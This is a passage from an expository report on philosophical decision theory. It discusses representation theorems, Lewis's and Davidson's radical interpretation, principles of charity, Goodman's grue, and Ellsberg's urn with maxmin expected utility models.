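Rules like cautious John's belong to rank-dependent utility theory, in which an agent's attitude to risk is separate from her credences and utilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a test for whether two theories describe the same states of mind in different notation. They do only if there is a fixed way to convert one theory's credences into the other's, and a fixed way to convert the utilities, so that every combination of credences and utilities yields the same preferences after conversion.

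Zynda's alternative passes this test. The square roots fail it if we take them to be John's credences and his caution to be a separate trait, because expected-utility theory has no such trait to convert. We could instead treat the square roots and the caution together as one way of having the standard credence of 0.9, but then 0.9 would no longer measure John's confidence alone. The paper also counts utilities that vary with the state, like Cleo's, as a real psychological difference.

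The standard description is simpler, and it would be a strange coincidence if John's caution exactly cancelled out his overconfidence. This seems to me a good reason to prefer the standard description when we know nothing else about him. But this preference rests on a principle of interpretation that is not part of the theorem, and other evidence could outweigh it. Confidence affects more than choices between acts. For example, John might tell his wife that he is almost certain the egg is good and then hardly be surprised when it smells. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* notes that a theorem that yields a unique probability function does not guarantee that this function measures the agent's confidence.

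### Being representable as having beliefs

Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally against using representation theorems to say what credences and utilities are. Being able to represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in peril and is confident he knows how to put her there, yet he keeps her safe. If we apply the theorem to his preferences, we get the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

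An interpretivist will doubt that this is possible. If Holmes prefers everything he used to prefer, what makes it true that he has Moriarty's beliefs? Meacham and Weisberg answer that ruling the case out requires an assumption about how beliefs and preferences are connected, which the theorem doesn't provide. They also think beliefs have important connections to other states, such as fear and anger. Many people who know cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. The case of Holmes is easier to believe if the blow changes his emotions, so that the thought of Adler in danger thrills him.

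The extra assumption could be an empirical claim or a definition. The strongest empirical claim is that people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting functions describe their minds. But people often violate the axioms, as in Allais's example. Many shoppers would also drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. A weaker claim is that expected-utility theory is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, predict people's choices better without being any less abstract.

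A weaker claim is that the functions would describe our credences and utilities if we satisfied the axioms. We have no evidence for this, since we have never met agents who satisfy them, and such agents could do so in various ways. The overconfident but cautious version of John is one example. The claim also gives no account of the credences of people who violate the axioms.

If we instead define "credence" as whatever function the theorem yields, nobody can refute us, but most people do not have credences in this sense. Those who do maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to maximise it would be pointless. We would also need a reason to think that the states defined this way are what we normally call beliefs.

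These arguments are strongest against accounts that rely on preferences alone. Lewis also used the way beliefs respond to evidence. He wanted to describe typical people, while allowing that individuals may differ. Elliott defends this approach and accepts that it idealises. If prospect theory describes typical people better, though, Lewis's followers need to explain why expected-utility theory is close enough.

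### Lewis's twisted beliefs and values

Lewis's own argument for underdetermination does not depend on his subject, Karl, being irrational. In Elliott's reconstruction, we assume that Karl's credences obey the laws of probability, that he updates them by conditionalising on what his senses register, that his ultimate values never change, and that he always does what he most prefers. We also know everything he does and senses, and what he would have done if he had sensed something else.

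Group the possible worlds into cells, so that worlds in the same cell are exactly alike in everything Karl ever does and senses. They might differ only in what happens in a galaxy whose light never reaches him. Take a cell with three worlds and the two interpretations mentioned at the start of the report:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, first interpretation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
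| Value, first interpretation | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Credence, twisted interpretation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Value, twisted interpretation | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The products of credence and value add up to 4.2 on both interpretations:

- 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.2
- 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5 = 4.2

The total credence is 0.6 on both interpretations, so the expected value of the cell is 4.2/0.6 = 7. Each option, such as raising his arm, includes all of a cell or none of it, so its expected value depends only on the total credence and expected value of each cell it includes. If these are the same on both interpretations for every cell, both give the same prediction of what Karl will do.

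Learning doesn't help distinguish the interpretations, because a piece of evidence also includes all of a cell or none of it. Suppose Karl gets evidence to which both interpretations gave a credence of 0.8. If it rules out the cell, all three worlds have credence 0 on both interpretations. If it doesn't, we divide each credence by 0.8. The first interpretation then gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, and the twisted one gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0. Both sets add up to 0.75, and the expected value of the cell is still 7. So the interpretations also agree about what Karl would do after any course of experience.

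Elliott discusses two ways we might still tell the interpretations apart. One is that they might come to predict different choices if Karl's values changed over time in a way that depended on his beliefs. For example, he might come to care more about someone only if he is confident that they love each other. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough for this to remove the problem.

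We might also identify Karl's beliefs and desires as separate physical states, as we did with Robo, and ask what he would do if we recombined them. The first credences with the twisted values give the cell an expected value of 6, while the twisted credences with the first values give 4.5. This difference could in principle expose the twisted interpretation. But another rival, with credences 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values 9, 6 and 3, only swaps worlds 1 and 3. Combining any values with the original credences gives the same result as swapping those values too and combining them with the swapped credences. The method we used for Robo would therefore not separate these credences if we could observe only choices between acts.

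Lewis's remedy was to exclude interpretations with unreasonable contents, which is a matter for the next section.

### Why the theorems do not refute Lewis

Ramsey's and Savage's theorems recover unique credences for agents much like Karl. Elliott explains that this does not contradict the result, because the theorems start from a ranking of the possibilities, and the facts about behaviour that Lewis allows do not give us one. The two interpretations differ over Karl's preferences. On the first he prefers world 3 to world 1, and on the twisted one he prefers world 1 to world 3. If we had a complete ranking, we could work out which interpretation is right.

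He considers two simpler explanations inadequate. One is that Lewis assumed Jeffrey's theory, which already leaves credences open. But J. R. G. Williams has derived the same kind of result for Lewis's causal decision theory, and Elliott has done so for theories like Savage's. The other is that Savage's theory requires too many acts, including constant ones. This is a serious problem if Karl cares about many things. But if Karl distinguishes only two or three kinds of outcome, for each kind there may well be a possible act that guarantees it, and Lewis's argument still applies.

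The deeper difficulty is that a theorem takes the agent's options as given, while an observer sees only behaviour. Suppose Karl sits in a room with an unlocked door that he believes is locked. If we count leaving as one of his options, we will conclude that he would rather stay, when he may be desperate to get out. Elliott requires only that an option be something the agent gives a credence above 0, but even then we can't list Karl's options without knowing some of his beliefs.

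Elliott then sets this problem aside and also assumes that Karl is never indifferent and that all the options are always available. Even so, we can't recover his ranking. Suppose Karl can have tea, coffee, cocoa or juice, and he chooses tea. To find out how he ranks coffee and cocoa, we would want him to learn only that he will have one of those two. But his evidence consists of detailed sights and sounds. Perhaps a waiter tells him that the tea and juice have run out because the morning delivery never came. Karl now suspects that the milk is old, and he orders coffee. This shows that he prefers coffee to cocoa when there has been no delivery, though on a normal day he might prefer cocoa.

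Giving Karl more options would not solve the problem. If he could make any proposition true, he would always choose the world he valued most, or the best one left after his evidence had ruled out others. We could learn from these choices how he ranks individual worlds. But to find his credences, we also need to know how he ranks less specific propositions, such as "world 1 or world 3", and he would never choose that if he could have the better of the two worlds.

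### Choosing from a shorter menu

Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by asking what Karl would choose if he had only two options. Elliott rejects the assumption that such hypothetical choices reveal Karl's actual preferences. Suppose Karl has a hundred options for the evening. He ranks a Thai restaurant first, singing a Bruce Springsteen ballad eighty-third and dancing like a chicken eighty-fourth. To compare the last two, decision theorists would ask what he would do if he could only sing or dance.

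If Karl did not know that his other options had disappeared, he would set off for the restaurant. If he did know, he would have very different beliefs about the world. He could learn that he will sing or dance and still think that he could have gone out to dinner, but not if he learned that he can do nothing else. He might then conclude that someone is holding him prisoner, and dance because he expects his captor to enjoy it. In that case, we could infer little from his choice about how he ranks singing and dancing now.

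This argument is weaker when the missing options make little difference to what the agent believes about the rest. Without his bin, John could not throw the egg away, but he would be just as confident that it was good and would still prefer the saucer to the bowl. Elliott accepts that hypothetical choices are a plausible guide to preferences when the restriction is minor. Given his argument, though, we need to know which of the agent's beliefs would stay the same before we infer a preference from a hypothetical choice.

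We could also leave all of Karl's options open and offer him £1,000 if he either sings or dances. He can still go to the restaurant, and the strangest thing he has to believe is that we are willing to pay. But we have to assume that he trusts us, and that he would not find it more humiliating to sing for money than to dance for it. A friend of Karl's could reasonably assume both, but a radical interpreter could not, because these are assumptions about what Karl believes and wants.

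## Adding principles of charity: Lewis, Davidson and their critics

Lewis's twisted interpretation of Karl predicts his behaviour exactly as well as the sensible one, so watching Karl for longer would never rule it out. Lewis excluded it by requiring an interpretation to give Karl beliefs and desires that make him mostly reasonable. Davidson similarly required an interpretation on which most of the sentences a speaker accepts are true. Philosophers call both requirements principles of charity.

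### Lewis's principles of 1974

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, used two principles to work out Karl's beliefs and desires:

- *Rationalisation*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, no other way of behaving at that moment should have a higher expected utility for him.
- *Charity*: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis suggested that some common method of learning should lead to roughly our beliefs from our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs from his. Some common set of basic values should likewise account for both our desires and his.

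Charity in this sense allows Karl to disagree with us. If he has spent his life on an island where every swan is black, he may believe that all swans are black, because we would too if we had seen only his swans. But we should not interpret him as believing that they turn white whenever nobody is looking.

Other principles in the paper connect Karl's attitudes with the meanings of his words. Lewis preferred to settle the attitudes first and then use them to interpret the language. He conjectured that if an interpretation satisfied Rationalisation and Charity perfectly, no other would. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott notes that Lewis gave no proof and would have taken a counterexample to show only that some constraints were missing. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, but it also means we can't count on determinacy until somebody has listed the constraints.

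### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise a puzzle about learning from experience. In one version, a stone is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the green emeralds people have examined so far are also grue. We expect emeralds that nobody examines before 2030 to be green, but someone who expected them to be grue would expect them to be blue.

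Suppose Karl packs emeralds for a living. When he has examined a stone and seen that it is green, he gives its box a green lining. Today he has to line a sealed box with an emerald inside that nobody has examined. The box will then sink to the bottom of the sea, and nobody will ever open it. Karl chooses a green lining again, and we consider two interpretations:

- *Green*: he is 90 per cent confident that the hidden emerald is green, and he wants linings to match stones.
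- *Grue*: he is 90 per cent confident that it is grue, and therefore blue. He wants linings to match stones that somebody has examined and to clash with all other stones.

If getting the combination he wants has utility 10 for him, and the other combination has utility 0, the expected utilities are the same:

| Interpretation | Green lining | Blue lining |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
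| Grue | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

New evidence would not help. If a geologist talked to Karl and he then switched to a blue lining, we would naturally conclude that he now expects a blue stone. On the grue interpretation, he now expects a green one and still wants a clash. Since he will never see the stone, we can always swap the colours in this way.

Lewis's solution was to presume that people do not have beliefs and desires with gerrymandered contents, which he called ineligible. Green things resemble each other, but "grue" is gerrymandered because its definition groups green things with blue things according to when somebody looked at them. The grue interpretation gives Karl an expectation and a desire with such contents. The green interpretation gives him neither and fits his behaviour equally well, so we should choose it.

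Karl's behaviour could override this presumption. Suppose he unwraps a newly mined emerald in 2031, gasps when he sees that it is green, and checks the date. A belief about grue would then explain his reaction better, despite its odd content.

Elliott points out that commentators have concentrated on this restriction, although Lewis had others. Lewis thought that nobody could intelligibly have a basic craving for a saucer of mud, and he limited which hypotheses a person may find plausible before seeing any evidence. That limit also counts against the grue interpretation, since someone who has seen thousands of green emeralds and expects the next one to be blue does not learn from experience as we do.

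But some rivals are less bizarre. Suppose Karl is only 70 per cent confident that the hidden stone is green, and that a match has utility 15 for him and a clash −5. The green lining then has expected utility 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 5 = 9, and the blue lining has 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 5 = 1, as before. To extend this interpretation to any evidence Karl might get, we halve his original credence and add 0.25. He is then never more than 75 per cent confident about the colour of a stone that nobody will see, and he cares twice as much about matching. This makes Karl cautious, with strong tastes, but none of his beliefs or desires is gerrymandered. To exclude this interpretation, Lewis would need an exact standard for how cautious a reasonable person is.

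### Karl and other people

Lewis later thought he had stated the problem too individualistically. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl with a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state normally stores a particular number in a register. One calculator has a defect, so the state doesn't have its usual causes and effects. Lewis says this calculator still has the number in its register, because the state normally stores that number in calculators of its type. Similarly, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in a state that is normally this belief in human beings, even if nothing in his behaviour suggests it.

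This view is a form of functionalism, on which a belief is an inner state that we identify by its typical causes and effects. Lewis thought that we all have a tacit theory of these causes and effects, much as we tacitly know grammar. His revised account has principles of fit, which connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour, and principles of humanity, which include the restrictions on contents.

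We test for fit by starting with some basic values and some credences that a person might have before any experience. For each possible course of experience, we work out how the credences would change and which act would then have the highest expected utility. The credences and values fit if each course of experience would put the person in a state that causes the corresponding act.

Suppose Karl hears a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella. One explanation is that he pays no attention to forecasts and just likes carrying umbrellas. If he would have left the umbrella at home after a forecast of sunshine, this explanation does not fit, even if he never hears such a forecast. Elliott rejects a comparison by Hattiangadi, in which one voter judges interpretations by Karl's evidence and another by his behaviour, because both would ignore what Karl would have done after a different forecast.

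Functionalism also solves the problem of the paralysed man who believes that it is raining. His state typically makes people reach for umbrellas, so it can be that belief even though he can't move. Elliott adds that Lewis required people to be reasonable enough, not perfectly rational. If a roulette player bets on red because black has come up six times, he probably thinks that red is due, which is an ordinary human mistake. We should not search for beliefs that would make his bet wise.

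Lewis's account requires a large amount of side information. To interpret Karl, we must first find inner states that play the right roles in most members of his kind, and these roles include what the states would do in other circumstances. We must also know what his kind is. Lewis accepts that this may be unclear, and that Karl's beliefs are indeterminate if different choices of kind lead to different interpretations.

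### Davidson's procedure

Davidson did not think we could identify a speaker's beliefs in detail before understanding her language. He proposed to find her beliefs, desires and meanings together, starting from her preferences about which sentences are true. Suppose Dora speaks a language we don't know. We learn that she would rather one of her sentences were true than another, though we don't know what either means.

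To apply Jeffrey's theory to these preferences, we need to recognise the words for "not", "and" and "or". Davidson noticed that recognising the word for "not both" is enough. "A not-both B" is true unless A and B are both true, so "A not-both A" means "not A". We can define "and" and "or" in a similar way.

Let "blik" be a word that joins two of Dora's sentences. If it means "not both", then "B blik (B blik B)" is a tautology for any sentence B, since B and its negation are never both true. In Jeffrey's theory, a tautology always lies between a sentence and its negation, unless the agent is certain about the sentence or indifferent to it. So we look for this pattern:

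Dora prefers A to "B blik (B blik B)" if and only if she prefers "B blik (B blik B)" to "A blik A".

If A is the sentence that says Dora will be promoted, her desirabilities from the earlier example are 1 for A, 0 for the tautology and −0.67 for "A blik A", which fits the pattern. If "blik" meant "or", "A blik A" would be equivalent to A and also have desirability 1. If it meant "neither … nor", "B blik (B blik B)" would be a contradiction, which has no place in the ranking. The truth of a compound sentence can depend on the truth of its two parts in 16 ways. If Dora's preferences are varied enough, only "not both" produces the pattern for every A and B.

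Once we have the connectives, Jeffrey's theory gives each sentence a credence and a desirability. Dora holds a sentence true if her credence in it is high enough. We can now look at how her credences change with her surroundings. If her credence in some sentence rises whenever it starts to rain near her, the sentence may mean that it is raining. For sentences about things we can't observe as directly, we look at which other sentences she treats as evidence for them. We then choose meanings on which most of the sentences she holds true are true.

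Davidson can start without knowing the content of any belief, which is impressive. But the preferences he starts from are themselves mental states, and observing them requires more than his description suggests. We might write two sentences on cards and promise to make true whichever one Dora picks. She would have to understand the game and trust us, and we could hardly promise to make true a sentence saying that she gets promoted. We also need her preferences about sentences like "B blik (B blik B)", which nobody has any reason to say. The procedure therefore uses a great deal of information, some of it about her mental states.

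Davidson's account also works only for speakers. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, quotes Davidson's claim that "there is no propositional thought without communication". His account therefore allows much less variety than Lewis's, because Lewis could assign beliefs to an animal if its inner states played the right roles.

### Which sentences does Dora hold true?

A further problem is that Jeffrey's theory usually leaves several credence functions open. Dora's credence that she will be either promoted or left where she is was 0.85 on one of our interpretations and 0.95 on the other. Suppose that holding a sentence true requires a credence of at least 0.9. Then Dora holds the sentence "I will keep my job" true only on the interpretation that gives her a credence of 0.95.

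Which interpretation we choose can affect how we translate her sentence. If her employer is about to dismiss her, the second interpretation makes her mistaken about her job, so charity gives us a reason to look for a different meaning for the sentence. The first interpretation doesn't make her mistaken, so we have no such reason. Her preferences leave open which sentences she holds true, so we can't find that out first and only then apply charity.

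Davidson could begin with sentences whose truth does not matter to Dora. Her credences in these are the same on every interpretation, so he might use them to start interpreting her language. He could also use charity to choose between the credence functions. If Dora has just read that the company is closing her office, a credence of 0.95 that she will keep her job looks less reasonable than 0.85. But he would need to know what she has read and understood, and often both credences will be reasonable.

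### Whose standards?

We still need to decide what counts as reasonable. An interpreter who is cautious about things nobody can check may prefer the interpretation on which Karl is 70 per cent confident about the hidden emerald, while a more trusting one may prefer 90 per cent. If each uses her own standards, Karl's beliefs seem to depend on who is interpreting him.

Lewis can reply that the standards belong to the psychology that people tacitly share. Those standards exclude the grue interpretation, since nobody's everyday psychology leads them to expect it. But they are unlikely to settle the choice between 70 and 90 per cent. Elliott reports that Lewis never spelled out the principles of humanity in much detail, and that he thought everyday psychology left many unusual cases unsettled.

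J. R. G. Williams instead argues in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2019) that the correct interpretation is, roughly, the one on which the agent responds best to her reasons for believing and acting. Karl's beliefs are coherent on the grue interpretation, but it fits his reasons badly, because the green emeralds he has seen give him no reason to expect a blue one. So we may not need a separate rule against gerrymandered contents. And if reasons are the same whoever does the interpreting, Karl's beliefs no longer depend on the interpreter's character. But we would need to know exactly how strongly the emeralds he has seen support a belief about the next one, and philosophers disagree about this. The roulette player is also a harder case for Williams than for Lewis, because an interpretation that made him as reasonable as possible might hide his mistake.

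McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, criticises Davidson's emphasis on truth. He argues that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's way, sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he considers absurd. Davidson welcomed the conclusion that most of our beliefs must be true. Lewis's version of charity does not imply this, because the common method of learning would lead a person with systematically misleading experiences to reasonable but false beliefs.

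### Using evidence without assuming it

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we can't apply Lewis's principle of charity without first knowing Karl's evidence. His evidence depends on what he experiences, and what he expects to see may affect what he sees. If we have to know his beliefs to work out his experiences, Lewis's account is circular, because it relies on those experiences to work out his beliefs.

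Elliott replies that Lewis meant us to look for a whole system of inner states that together play the roles of experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions, not to find the experiences first. Suppose round things in front of people's eyes typically cause a certain state. This makes it a good candidate for being the experience of seeing something round, but it must also have the right effects. If people in this state went on to treat the thing as square, it would not be that experience. Physical causes constrain the whole system at one end and bodily movements at the other, so we don't need to know the content of any single state in advance.

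The same reply applies to options. Williams describes an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. Rationalisation can never exclude interpreting an agent this way, because an act with no alternatives trivially has the highest expected utility. But someone with an ordinary life and reasonable initial beliefs would not come to believe this about her options. Evidence and charity can therefore exclude the interpretation, even though we did not begin with a list of Karl's options.

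Williams first determines what an agent perceives and which options she has, and only then looks for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of her. Elliott doubts that we can determine someone's options independently of her beliefs, and thinks we don't need to.

Elliott's reply answers the charge of circularity, since it is not circular to solve several equations at once. It also undermines the trilemma's assumption that Lewis must begin with a representation theorem. But a set of equations can have many solutions, and Elliott does not show that this set has only one. He concedes that Lewis gave no complete account of how experiences reduce to physical facts, and adds that nobody else has one.

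### Is the remaining indeterminacy harmless?

Lewis does not expect a single best interpretation in every case. If several schemes of interpretation tie for best but disagree about Karl's attitudes, those attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. Lewis suggests we could then say that Karl has only the attitudes that all the best schemes attribute to him or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them attributes to him.

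Suppose the two moderate interpretations of Karl tie. On both, he thinks the hidden emerald is more likely to be green than blue, and it may not matter that they differ on how much more likely. Dora's case is worse because her two interpretations differ on which she thinks is more likely, promotion or no change. On the cautious policy, she therefore has no opinion about this, while on the daring policy she has two opposite opinions. Neither description seems right if she has a definite view that her preferences happen not to reveal.

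Davidson compared harmless indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The numbers differ, but whether it is freezing outside doesn't depend on the scale. According to Curry, Davidson denied that two equally good interpretations could differ in any more substantial way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a stronger thesis, that there can never be a single correct way of determining what people mean and believe. It traces this thesis to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, whose work influenced Davidson.

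The comparison with temperature does not apply to Dora's case. We can convert a Fahrenheit temperature to Celsius without knowing anything else, and the conversion never changes which of two days is warmer. To convert Dora's credences from one interpretation to the other, we also need her desirabilities, and the conversion reverses whether she considers promotion or no change more likely. Davidson would therefore have to show that charity excludes one of these interpretations, or accept that there is no fact about which outcome she considers more likely.

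### Starting from comparisons of likelihood

We could avoid Dora's problem by not using preferences. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, starts from comparative beliefs, such as the belief that rain is more likely than not. On his account, called epistemic interpretivism, your credences are the numbers that make best sense of your comparative beliefs. These numbers are estimates of truth values (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one).

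Konek gives the example of a grandmother who predicts the weather from the behaviour of cows and a feeling in her bones. A weather app happens to give probabilities that support exactly her opinions. Those probabilities make sense of her opinions even if she has never seen the app, and would do so even if nobody had calculated them.

The numbers must support the person's comparative beliefs as strongly as possible and be at least as close to rational as any other numbers that do this. Konek suggests explaining rationality in terms of accuracy. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.25 in rain and 0.25 in no rain. Whatever the weather, the squared errors of her estimates add up to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. With 0.5 in each, they would add up to only 0.5. Similar improvements are possible for any credences that violate the laws of probability, but not for credences that obey them.

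If the grandmother believes only that rain is more likely than not and that neither is certain, any credence in rain between 0.5 and 1 satisfies the conditions. Konek thinks this is the right result, because she has so few opinions. He adds that we could narrow the range by considering more of her attitudes, or how her opinions change over time.

Oddly, a less rational person can have more definite credences. Imagine someone who considers rain, no rain and a plain contradiction equally likely, and a tautology more likely than any of them. No probability function fits these opinions. Her estimates must therefore be some number x for each of the first three and a higher number for the tautology, which we can set at 1. The nearest coherent credences are 0 for the contradiction and 0.5 each for rain and no rain. If we measure the distance by adding the squared differences, it is

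x² + 2(x − 0.5)²

This is 0.5 when x is 0 and 0.25 when x is 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 1/6 when x is 1/3. So she has a credence of 1/3 in rain, in no rain and in the contradiction. Konek admits that the result depends on how we measure distance and on what it means for estimates to support an opinion.

His account covers incoherent people and people who want nothing, such as the Zen monk. But he treats comparative beliefs as basic, so his account, like Joyce's separate ranking of confidence, only helps us infer some beliefs from others.

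### The priest and the deacon

Curry denies that any single set of norms determines what people believe. He imagines a parishioner who goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but also says that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her deacon and her priest agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but disagree about whether she believes in the resurrection. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she does not. The priest thinks that taking part thoughtfully in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, and concludes that she does.

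Other interpretivists would say that at most one of them is right, except perhaps in rare cases. Davidson would favour the interpretation that makes the parishioner more intelligible. Dennett would favour the one that predicts her behaviour better, though he allows for ties. Bruno Mölder appeals to how ordinary members of the community would interpret her. Curry replies that people attribute beliefs for all these purposes and others, including to judge and influence each other, so he doesn't choose one. He says that she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model of that belief, but not relative to the deacon's.

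Curry supports this with research on how people understand each other. Members of cultures with few words for mental states seem to use coarser models of belief, and people use more nuanced models for members of their own group than for outsiders. This variation is also a problem for Lewis, whose standards of reasonableness come from a psychology that we are all supposed to share. But Curry also thinks that upbringing and social pressure make our models so similar that they conflict only in unusual cases.

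An interpreter can still be wrong on this view. If the deacon wrongly thought that the parishioner never went to mass, he could misjudge how well she fits his own model. Once we specify whose model to use, her behaviour, thoughts and feelings can settle whether she has the belief. The model is a fact about the interpreter's mind, so it does not presuppose the parishioner's beliefs, although Curry's examples also rely on knowing what she thinks and feels. The priest and the deacon might both accept a more detailed description of her attitude, as sceptical but reverent. They would then be disagreeing about which attitudes to call belief in the resurrection, and they could keep disagreeing even if neither was uncertain about anything in her mind.

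## Interpreting agents who are not coherent expected-utility maximisers

So far, interpreting an agent as reasonable has mostly meant treating her as having one coherent credence function and maximising expected utility. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) describes choices that no such function fits, although many of the people who make them are thoughtful and stand by them. Theorists have responded by weakening the axioms to cover more behaviour, but then several interpretations usually fit the same behaviour again.

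### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow. Fay doesn't know how many of the 60 are black. She will draw one ball, and we ask her to choose first between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

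Fay prefers I to II and IV to III, which Ellsberg reports as a very frequent pattern. If she maximises expected utility with a probability function P, her preferences imply that

- P(red) > P(black)
- P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

The second line reduces to P(black) > P(red), so no probability function fits. Bets III and IV differ from I and II only in what they pay on yellow, so Fay's choices violate the sure-thing principle whatever the money is worth to her. We therefore can't explain them by supposing that $100 is worth more to her if the ball is a certain colour, as money was worth more to Cleo if she fell ill. We could restore coherence by redescribing the outcomes, as Broome did with Allais's choices, but this would make the interpretation less determinate, just as it did there.

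Ellsberg collected his responses informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he cites an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, but Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg last tested him. Many people stick to their choices after thinking about the conflict with the axioms, so we can't easily dismiss those choices as slips.

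Fay's choices still reveal some of her credences. We may be able to tell that she has credence 1/3 in red and 2/3 in "black or yellow". The trouble is limited to events that include only one of black and yellow, the colours whose proportions she doesn't know. Her indifference between a bet on black and a bet on yellow doesn't show that she considers the two colours equally likely. As Ellsberg notes about a similar case, someone who looks only at the worst outcome of each bet would be indifferent too.

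### Judging acts by their worst expected utility

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler represent an agent like Fay with a set of probability functions. She values each act at its lowest expected utility across these functions and chooses the act with the highest value.

To find Fay's set, we can compare her bets on the urn with bets on a draw from 90 numbered tickets. Suppose she finds $100 on black exactly as good as $100 on any 15 of the tickets, and $100 on "red or yellow" exactly as good as $100 on any 45. Her lowest probability for black is then 15/90, or 1/6. Her lowest probability for "not black" is 45/90, or 1/2, so her highest probability for black is also 1/2. If we give $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the lowest expected utilities are 1/3 for bet I, 1/6 for II, 1/2 for III and 2/3 for IV. This explains both of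 her choices.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, acts can have lotteries with known chances as prizes, so we can mix two acts by letting a coin toss decide which one pays. Expected-utility theory requires that Fay's preference between two acts stay the same when we mix both with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same prize for every colour. They also require her to like a mixture of two acts at least as much as either one if she is indifferent between them. For example, if a coin toss decides whether Fay bets on black or yellow, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. She prefers this to betting on either colour alone, where her worst-case chance is 1/6.

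If her preferences also satisfy some standard conditions, such as completeness and transitivity, exactly one closed and convex set of probability functions represents them under this rule. Her utilities are then unique, apart from changes of scale. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary.

Even this result hides some indeterminacy. Suppose Fay knows that the urn came from one of two factories, one of which always puts in 15 black balls and the other 45. She might consider only two probability functions, which give black 1/6 and 1/2. The lowest expected utility of an act on the urn is always at one end of the range, so she would make the same choices if she also considered everything in between. The theorem gives the full range because it is restricted to convex sets.

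### A wider range of beliefs with less caution

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents give all the weight to the worst case. Suppose we also allow agents who give some weight to the best case. We can then explain Fay's choices with a set in which the probability of black runs from 0 to 2/3, if she gives a weight of 3/4 to the lowest expected utility and 1/4 to the highest.

| Bet | Probability of winning, narrow set | Value, worst case only | Probability of winning, wide set | Value, weights 3/4 and 1/4 |
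|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/6 |
| III | 1/2 to 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/2 |
| IV | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two descriptions agree about every act on the urn, not only these four. Let an act have utilities r, b and y if the ball is red, black or yellow, and let q be the probability of black. The expected utility is

r/3 + q × b + (2/3 − q) × y = r/3 + 2y/3 + q × (b − y)

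If b is greater than y, the worst case is the lowest q and the best case is the highest. The narrow description uses q = 1/6, and the wide one uses 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. If y is greater than b, the worst case is the highest q. The narrow description uses q = 1/2, and the wide one uses 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. The result is the same for lottery prizes, because they enter the formula through their expected utility.

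There are infinitely many such descriptions. The probability of black could range from 1/12 to 7/12, for example, with weights of 5/6 and 1/6. If the range is centred on 1/3, her choices determine only the product of half its width and the difference between the two weights, which is 1/6 in each case. As with Ana's umbrella, they determine neither factor. On the narrow description, Fay rules out any probability of black below 1/6, while on the wide one she takes seriously the possibility that no ball is black.

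Ellsberg's own rule provides another description. It takes a weighted average of the expected utility on the agent's best estimate of the probabilities and the lowest expected utility on any estimate she considers reasonable. If Fay's best estimate is 1/3 for each colour, she considers everything from 0 to 2/3 reasonable for black, and she gives each part a weight of 1/2, then bet II is worth 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6 and bet III is worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. So Fay might have a definite opinion that the colours are equally likely but not trust it very much. The weight on the best estimate represents her confidence in it, so if she sees a sample of balls and becomes more confident, her choices move closer to those of an expected-utility maximiser.

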